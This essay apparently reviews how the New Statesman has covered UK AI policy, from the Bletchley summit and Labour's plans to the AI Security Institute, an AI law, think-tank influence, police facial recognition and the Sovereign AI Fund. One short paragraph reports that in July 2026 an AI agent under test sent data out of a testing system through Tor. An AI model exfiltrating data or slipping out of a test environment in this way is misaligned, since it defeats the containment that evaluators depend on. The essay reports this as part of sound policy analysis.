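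Kyle wanted to require developers of frontier AI to report on their work, test their models for safety, and keep them secure so that dangerous technology did not spread by accident. He also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up decisions by existing regulators so that, for example, new medicines would reach NHS patients sooner. Despite its name, the office would not police AI companies. Labour also promised ten-year budgets for research and a new body, Skills England, to improve training.

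Dawood found large gaps in Labour's position on regulation. The party had not said whether it would set up a new watchdog or extend the remit of an existing body, perhaps the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Lucy Powell, the former shadow digital secretary, had suggested licensing AI like medicines and nuclear power. This would be much stricter than Kyle's plan, because companies would need permission to go ahead instead of only having a duty to report. An unnamed industry source told Dawood that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, and warned that it would need tiers to avoid hurting small firms.

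The named experts mostly agreed that Labour should legislate, or at least regulate more nimbly. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said regulation would be much harder once AI was built into the economy. Kirsty Innes of Labour Together wanted regulators to let firms test products under supervision, as financial regulators do. Kriti Sharma, an executive at Thomson Reuters, suggested labels telling people when they were chatting to a machine. Neil Ross of TechUK, the industry's trade body, welcomed Labour's attention to the sector. Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute asked for digital skills across the school curriculum. The group was well informed, but Dawood quoted nobody who studied catastrophic risk and no Conservative defending the government's approach.

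That may be why one tension went unexamined. Innes praised Labour for caring about people's lives now instead of "what might happen in 50 years' time". Yet the duties Kyle proposed applied to the most advanced models, which had worried the delegates at Bletchley. Labour had accepted much of Sunak's view of the danger and disagreed with him mainly about whether companies should be compelled to cooperate.

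Kyle also told Dawood that America and the EU were moving ahead with "real safeguards", but the American ones were fragile. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Dawood mentioned, had no legal force. Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety was easier to undo than an act of Parliament would have been, and Dunn later reported that Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in the White House.

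Labour became more specific early in 2024, when Kyle told the BBC that companies would have to tell the government when they planned systems above a certain capability and run safety tests under "independent oversight". Silicon UK reported in *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* that this would have gone further than the voluntary testing companies had agreed to at the summit. Labour repeated its promise of binding rules in its manifesto that summer but has not yet put them into law.

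### Did the summit worry about the wrong things?

Critics on both the left and the right worried that the summit was neglecting more immediate concerns. The Trades Union Congress warned Sunak not to lose sight of the "here and now" threats to people's jobs. A writer for ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative supporters, complained that the summit had abandoned real concerns for "sci-fi narratives about the impending AI apocalypse" and said politicians should leave existential risk to philosophers. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published that week, reported that only 18 per cent of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, against 50 per cent who thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

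As a remedy, IPPR asked for a powerful new supervisor, but the ConservativeHome writer wanted Sunak to use the summit to promote Britain's existing system, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field.

The best defence of the summit came from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin argued that without Bletchley there would have been no summit at all, since Britain had not won an Olympic-style contest to host it. Governments had never held a comparable conversation about the internet, which engineers had built without planning for people who would abuse it. Bletchley had started such a conversation about AI, with China present and further meetings planned in South Korea and France.

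Martin also gave the critics some of their best evidence. Governments had once worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that exaggerating the existential threat from AI would lead them to repeat that mistake.

The meetings in Seoul and Paris took place, which supports Martin's claim that Bletchley began something, but they produced no binding limits. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) still treats American and Chinese support as necessary for any global guardrails. Ministers haven't settled the argument about priorities either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree which risks its rules should cover.

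The critics were right that the summit offered little to someone about to lose a job to software. But their division between present harms and science fiction has aged badly. The institute Sunak launched that week tests how well models can hack, and by 2026 that ability was a practical problem for hospitals and banks as well as a worry about the distant future.

### The institute in passing

The New Statesman has paid surprisingly little attention to the AI Safety Institute. Before the institute existed, the magazine reprinted Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* from the trade title Tech Monitor. The article covered Sunak's announcement that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models. Morrison asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying that it supported Sunak's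 work and looked forward to collaborating.

It was the right question, but the magazine's later articles hardly returned to it. Dawood gave the new institute part of one sentence. When the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the comment in the New Statesman came from a guest, a Liberal Democrat MP. Collins (2025), in *We must build public trust in AI and shift the culture*, wondered whether the change was a "branding exercise" to please Musk, and objected that the institute would no longer focus on bias and free speech. She also attacked Labour for refusing to sign what she called the Paris Agreement on AI Safety, which was in fact a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about safety. The magazine's own leader on AI policy, published a month after the renaming, did not mention the institute.

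Other organisations raised questions that Collins did not. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier AI itself had security weaknesses.

The New Statesman's fullest account of the AI Safety Institute appears to be a single paragraph from April 2026. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. In *Mythos and the insecurity avalanche*, Dunn (2026) mocked the excitement and turned to the institute for "a more sober analysis". Its testers had called Mythos "a step up" on earlier models. Mythos was the first model to complete a long simulated attack that would take an experienced person about 20 hours, but the testers could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended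 systems.

Dunn used the institute well here, to check a company's description of its own product. He went slightly beyond the evidence when he concluded that Mythos was not "a doomsday device for cyber security", because the testers had left open how it would perform against strong defences. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also described a "significant improvement" in attacks that require many steps. Dunn's long investigation that month called the institute a global leader in its field, but otherwise only listed it among bodies that had competed for influence in Whitehall without clear authority over AI.

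These articles leave out how much testing the institute does. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and later published its findings from two years of work. It was the only government body outside America to get Mythos for safety testing, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

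The testing carries risks too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that an AI agent had sent data out of a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards to measure what it could do.

The New Statesman's most serious omission was not reporting that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill, and that its early access to models has been under threat. Other political magazines have covered this. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The subject would have fitted well in Dunn's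 investigation of Britain's reliance on foreign AI.

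## How has it judged Labour's AI plans in government?

Most of the New Statesman's coverage of Labour's AI policy since July 2024 has been critical. The New Statesman warned in a March 2025 leader that the government was "mutely accepting technological progress as a moral good". The criticism in signed and guest articles has been more specific. It covers the lack of an AI law, the influence of a think tank with a billionaire patron, police use of facial recognition and the American ownership of companies that British taxpayers support.

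### Does Britain need an AI law?

*Does the UK need an AI Act?*, published in a printed supplement by the New Statesman's Spotlight in June 2025, collects answers from six specialists. Its unsigned introduction says that Keir Starmer and Peter Kyle, then science secretary, "seem to be mirroring" America's light regulation. Five of the six specialists wanted more regulation than Labour was offering, but they disagreed about what kind.

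They differed first over how much a law should cover. Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, wanted a broad act that would settle who is liable when an AI system fails or discriminates, give people some recourse when a machine makes a decision about them, and strengthen Britain's 90 or so existing regulators. She said the Conservatives had intended their policy of leaving AI to those regulators only as a stopgap.

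Jakob Mökander, director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, thought sweeping laws were "mistaken". He argued that AI poses different risks in different settings, and that a single law could burden harmless products. He preferred to give more money, expertise and legal tools to existing watchdogs such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. He did support a narrow law on the safety of frontier models, which is roughly what Labour had promised. But he wanted the AI Security Institute to remain a research body, without the "distraction of enforcement powers", and didn't say who would enforce the new law.

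Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, who study responsible technology, were less attached to any particular law. They noted that the European Union was discussing whether to relax its AI Act less than a year after it came into force. Above all, they wanted ministers to make up their minds. Britain is a fairly small market, and they thought companies would avoid it if they couldn't tell what the rules would be.

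The contributors also disagreed about whether the law should regulate the companies that build AI or the ways people use it. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and digital rights activist, wanted rules for its use in areas such as health, education and transport. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to bear more responsibility. He complained that British regulation tends to reach only organisations further down the supply chain, even when the developer is better placed to prevent the harm. A hospital that buys a chatbot can't retrain the model, for example. But the developer can't foresee everything a hospital will do with it, so a good law would probably need to place duties on both. Kidron's own remedies are consistent with this, since they include product safety and corporate liability.

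The last disagreement was over whether to focus on present harms or future models. Ministers had said their bill would regulate "tomorrow's models not today's", which Birtwistle called extremely narrow. He wanted to judge any bill by whether it dealt with everyday harms such as bias and fraud, while Mökander thought frontier safety was a good place to start. Birtwistle also complained that developers decide for themselves whether to release unsafe models. Work on everyday harms and frontier safety is easier to combine than the disagreement suggests, because a regulator with the power to stop a release could use it against a tool for fraud or a model that was dangerously good at hacking.

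Birtwistle cited a survey in which 88 per cent of people thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product. This result is weaker support than it sounds, because the question assumes that the product is harmful, and in practice the difficulty is deciding which products are harmful.

### Would regulation slow AI down?

In *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, published in the same supplement, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones argued that clear rules would speed up the use of AI. Many organisations hesitate, he wrote, because they are unsure about liability and public acceptance. His party colleague Collins had similarly argued in March that Britain lagged behind other economies in using AI and that people wouldn't adopt it without trust.

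This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, which has a lot to lose from a lawsuit. But Clement-Jones supported it mainly with an analogy to environmental rules that encouraged cleaner technology. Birtwistle had slightly better evidence, the government's own market research, which found that the "wild west" in AI was lowering business confidence. Still, a law gives businesses little certainty until someone has worked out how to comply with it. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

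Copyright has been harder still. In *The government is moving too slowly on AI*, the Conservative peer Jonathan Camrose admitted that as a minister in 2023 he had "grossly underestimated" the problem. After months of talks he concluded that he could satisfy the artists and publishers or the AI companies, but not both. He argued that a strict British law might fail because developers could train their models abroad, and because a rule requiring companies to declare all their training material would be almost impossible to check.

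Camrose's first point is a good reply to the magazine's leader on copyright. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim over training against Stability AI, a London company, because Getty lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Camrose proposed putting a digital watermark in every file to carry its licence terms. The article accuses the government of slowness, but this remedy would be slow too, because it would need global agreement on the design. It would also need a watermark that nobody could remove, and it would do little for work that companies have already copied.

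The Labour MPs Chi Onwurah and Josh Simons were among the contributors to the New Statesman's supplement *AI Governance* (2025).

### Who has ministers' ears?

Three months after it printed Mökander's advice, the magazine published *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). The investigation reported that the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, the founder of the American software company Oracle, had given or pledged at least £257m to the institute since 2021. The institute's turnover was $145.3m in 2023, while IPPR's income was £4.3m in 2023-24. Oracle had earned £1.1bn from the British public sector since the start of 2022, so it had a large interest in ministers' decisions.

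The investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents under freedom of information law.

The documents mainly show that the institute had access to government. In May 2024 it proposed a "single front door" to NHS data, and said an organisation outside the NHS should host the data under government control. Less than two months after Labour's victory, a senior health official asked Charlotte Refsum, the institute's health policy director, to help design a public consultation on GP data. Refsum then joined a government working group on data and technology for the ten-year NHS plan. The finished plan included both of the institute's May 2024 proposals.

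Kyle was receptive too. Blair told him in a private meeting that there was "no other route to growth" besides AI, and encouraged him to meet a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with the Tony Blair Institute on the national data library, a planned scheme for sharing government data. Geoghegan and Bulman also found that Tom Westgarth had joined the small government team working on the AI Opportunities Action Plan while Blair's institute paid his salary. In the June feature, Mökander had urged ministers to carry out that plan, and Spotlight had not told readers about the connection.

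None of this proves that the institute changed a decision. Cathie Sudlow, a health data scientist, had also recommended a national health data service, in an independent review in November 2024. The new service went to Wellcome, a medical research charity, not Oracle. Geoghegan and Bulman also make too much of an institute paper that recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the benefits department, which are all Oracle clients. Most large departments probably are too, since the government has hired Oracle hundreds of times.

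A more damaging institute paper, from August 2024, found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on a system that Oracle already ran, and called a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". The institute says it does not advocate for any technology provider. It may have preferred Oracle's system on its merits, but it still recommended a product from its largest known donor's company.

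The claims about the institute's culture depend much more on testimony. One former senior adviser called Oracle and the institute "inseparable" on technology policy. Others described joint retreats and work that felt like "tech sales", and two employees remembered sections about risk disappearing from a draft report. Readers can't check these accounts, and staff who left because they disliked Ellison's influence may have been more willing to talk. But 29 interviews is a large number, and one critic, Marvin Akuagwuagwu, spoke under his own name. He worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa and said senior colleagues had dismissed his concerns about unreliable electricity and cybersecurity. The institute's own financial documents also show that it offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and to more than four in five by 2022.

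The institute replied that it and Oracle were "two separate entities" and that governments alone chose their suppliers. It had previously said it ring-fenced donations and had no conflict of interest. Oracle and Ellison's foundation did not respond, and the reporters did not suggest anyone had broken the law. The government said it engaged with a "wide range of stakeholders" and published details of ministers' meetings every quarter. That doesn't answer the point about Westgarth, because a list of meetings won't show the public that an outside organisation is paying someone to work on government policy.

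In a version published by Democracy for Sale, *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin also reported that Kirsty Innes had just become a special adviser in Kyle's old department. Innes had spoken for Labour Together in the New Statesman's 2023 supplement and had earlier worked for Blair's institute. Blair was not the only AI enthusiast with access to ministers. The New Statesman reported in April 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on whether AI was an existential threat, presented the technology to Starmer's cabinet as a solution.

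### Police AI

The narrow bill that Mökander supported would not cover facial recognition, which uses specialised software rather than the general-purpose models Labour promised to regulate. Storer (2026) reported in *Who governs police AI?* that the Home Office was spending £115m on a centre called Police.AI to introduce AI tools across all 43 forces in England and Wales. Police already ran more than 25,000 searches a month comparing images from CCTV, phones and doorbells with custody photographs. In London, live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, had helped officers arrest more than 1,300 suspects in 21 months.

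Storer's clearest example of harm is the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton. Software had matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, said that Thames Valley Police had about 40 "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, but consulted none of them before the arrest.

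Neville also used freedom of information law to show that, of the 10,431 suspects the Met identified from images in a year, software identified only 2,126 and people identified the rest. He asked why the police were spending money on technology instead of staff. But the totals don't show how much each method cost or how often it was wrong, and Neville trains super recognisers himself.

Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary, found that only eight of 42 matches in the Met's trials were correct, an error rate of 81 per cent, but those trials ended in 2019. For the year to September 2025, the Met reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests, which is far better, though eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Choudhury's arrest came from a search of stored images, so it is weak evidence of how accurate live cameras are.

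Murray's legal argument doesn't depend on the old figure. He told Storer that without legislation, the police set their own standards and are in effect "testing AI tools on the public". Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, replied that its use was lawful and subject to strict controls and independent oversight. Police chiefs said AI could save six million hours of work a year, equivalent to 3,000 officers. The Home Office had consulted on new laws, but the consultation's stated purpose was to let forces use the technology "with greater confidence and more often".

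William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, was more moderate. He accepted that mistakes would happen and wanted clear procedures for dealing with them. He praised Essex Police for pausing its live cameras after finding a problem with the algorithm. He feared that Parliament would weaken the oversight rules, and wanted those rules to also cover footage from shops and other private sources, which police use as evidence.

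In June, after Storer's article, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation whenever they wanted to use a new technology. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, an article for the civil liberties group Liberty, agreed that a new law for every tool would be impractical, but objected that police had been introducing AI systems for years without oversight. Researchers had just counted more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. If Parliament can't legislate for each tool, that is a fairly good argument for the kind of broad law Neff wanted.

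### Who should own British AI?

Starmer's government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026, with £500m for British start-ups, to make the country less dependent on American and Chinese technology. Darling reported in July that over a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to the money. The disclosures came from requests by his own organisation, The New Contract, and he used them to argue for more public control of AI.

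The American ownership is embarrassing for a fund with "sovereign" in its name, but Darling doesn't say how many companies it had backed or what counts as American-owned. He quotes no reply from the government. He also exaggerates in calling ministers "helpless" to stop the companies relocating or selling to a technology giant. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the takeover of an AI company on security grounds. They have much less power to stop one from moving abroad, though conditions on the funding could have helped prevent that.

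Darling wanted more public investment in computing power and strict conditions on private companies' access to public data, land and energy. He also wanted the government to buy more from British suppliers and support co-operatives. He cited a study that linked France's policy of favouring open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, to a 9 to 18 per cent annual rise in technology start-ups. He illustrated the danger of dependence with American export controls that had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models from users worldwide.

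British ownership of start-ups would not have prevented that, because a wholly British-owned company can still run on an American model. Training a competitive model would cost far more than the fund's £500m, which is about a thousandth of the $700bn that O'Reilly says the industry is spending. Darling partly accepts this. He writes that no mid-sized economy can stand apart from Washington and Beijing, and proposes that Britain develop open models and shared infrastructure with Europe, Canada and the democracies of East Asia.

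### Burnham's change of direction

Darling was writing just before Andy Burnham became prime minister. The Financial Times had reported that Burnham's team planned to "reset" the AI strategy by courting American companies less and giving more attention to British alternatives and workers. Darling welcomed the idea. UnHerd (2026), an online magazine, scornfully asked where Britain was supposed to turn when America and China accounted for about 90 per cent of global AI. Darling's proposed alliance of middle-sized democracies is an answer, but it would have to be built largely from the other 10 per cent.

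According to the standfirst of the New Statesman's *The UK must not surrender to the inevitability of US tech*, the "real question" for Burnham is who owns AI and who benefits from it. This may be Darling's article under another headline. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought Burnham would struggle to balance his priorities at home with a more difficult world abroad.

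The magazine appears to have published little on Burnham's AI policy since then, so its main judgment is a cautious welcome for a plan he had not yet carried out. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that people must keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He meant control of the machines, whereas Darling had been asking whether Britain could control the companies. Burnham could get his international agreement on human oversight and still leave the NHS, the police and the civil service dependent on American suppliers.
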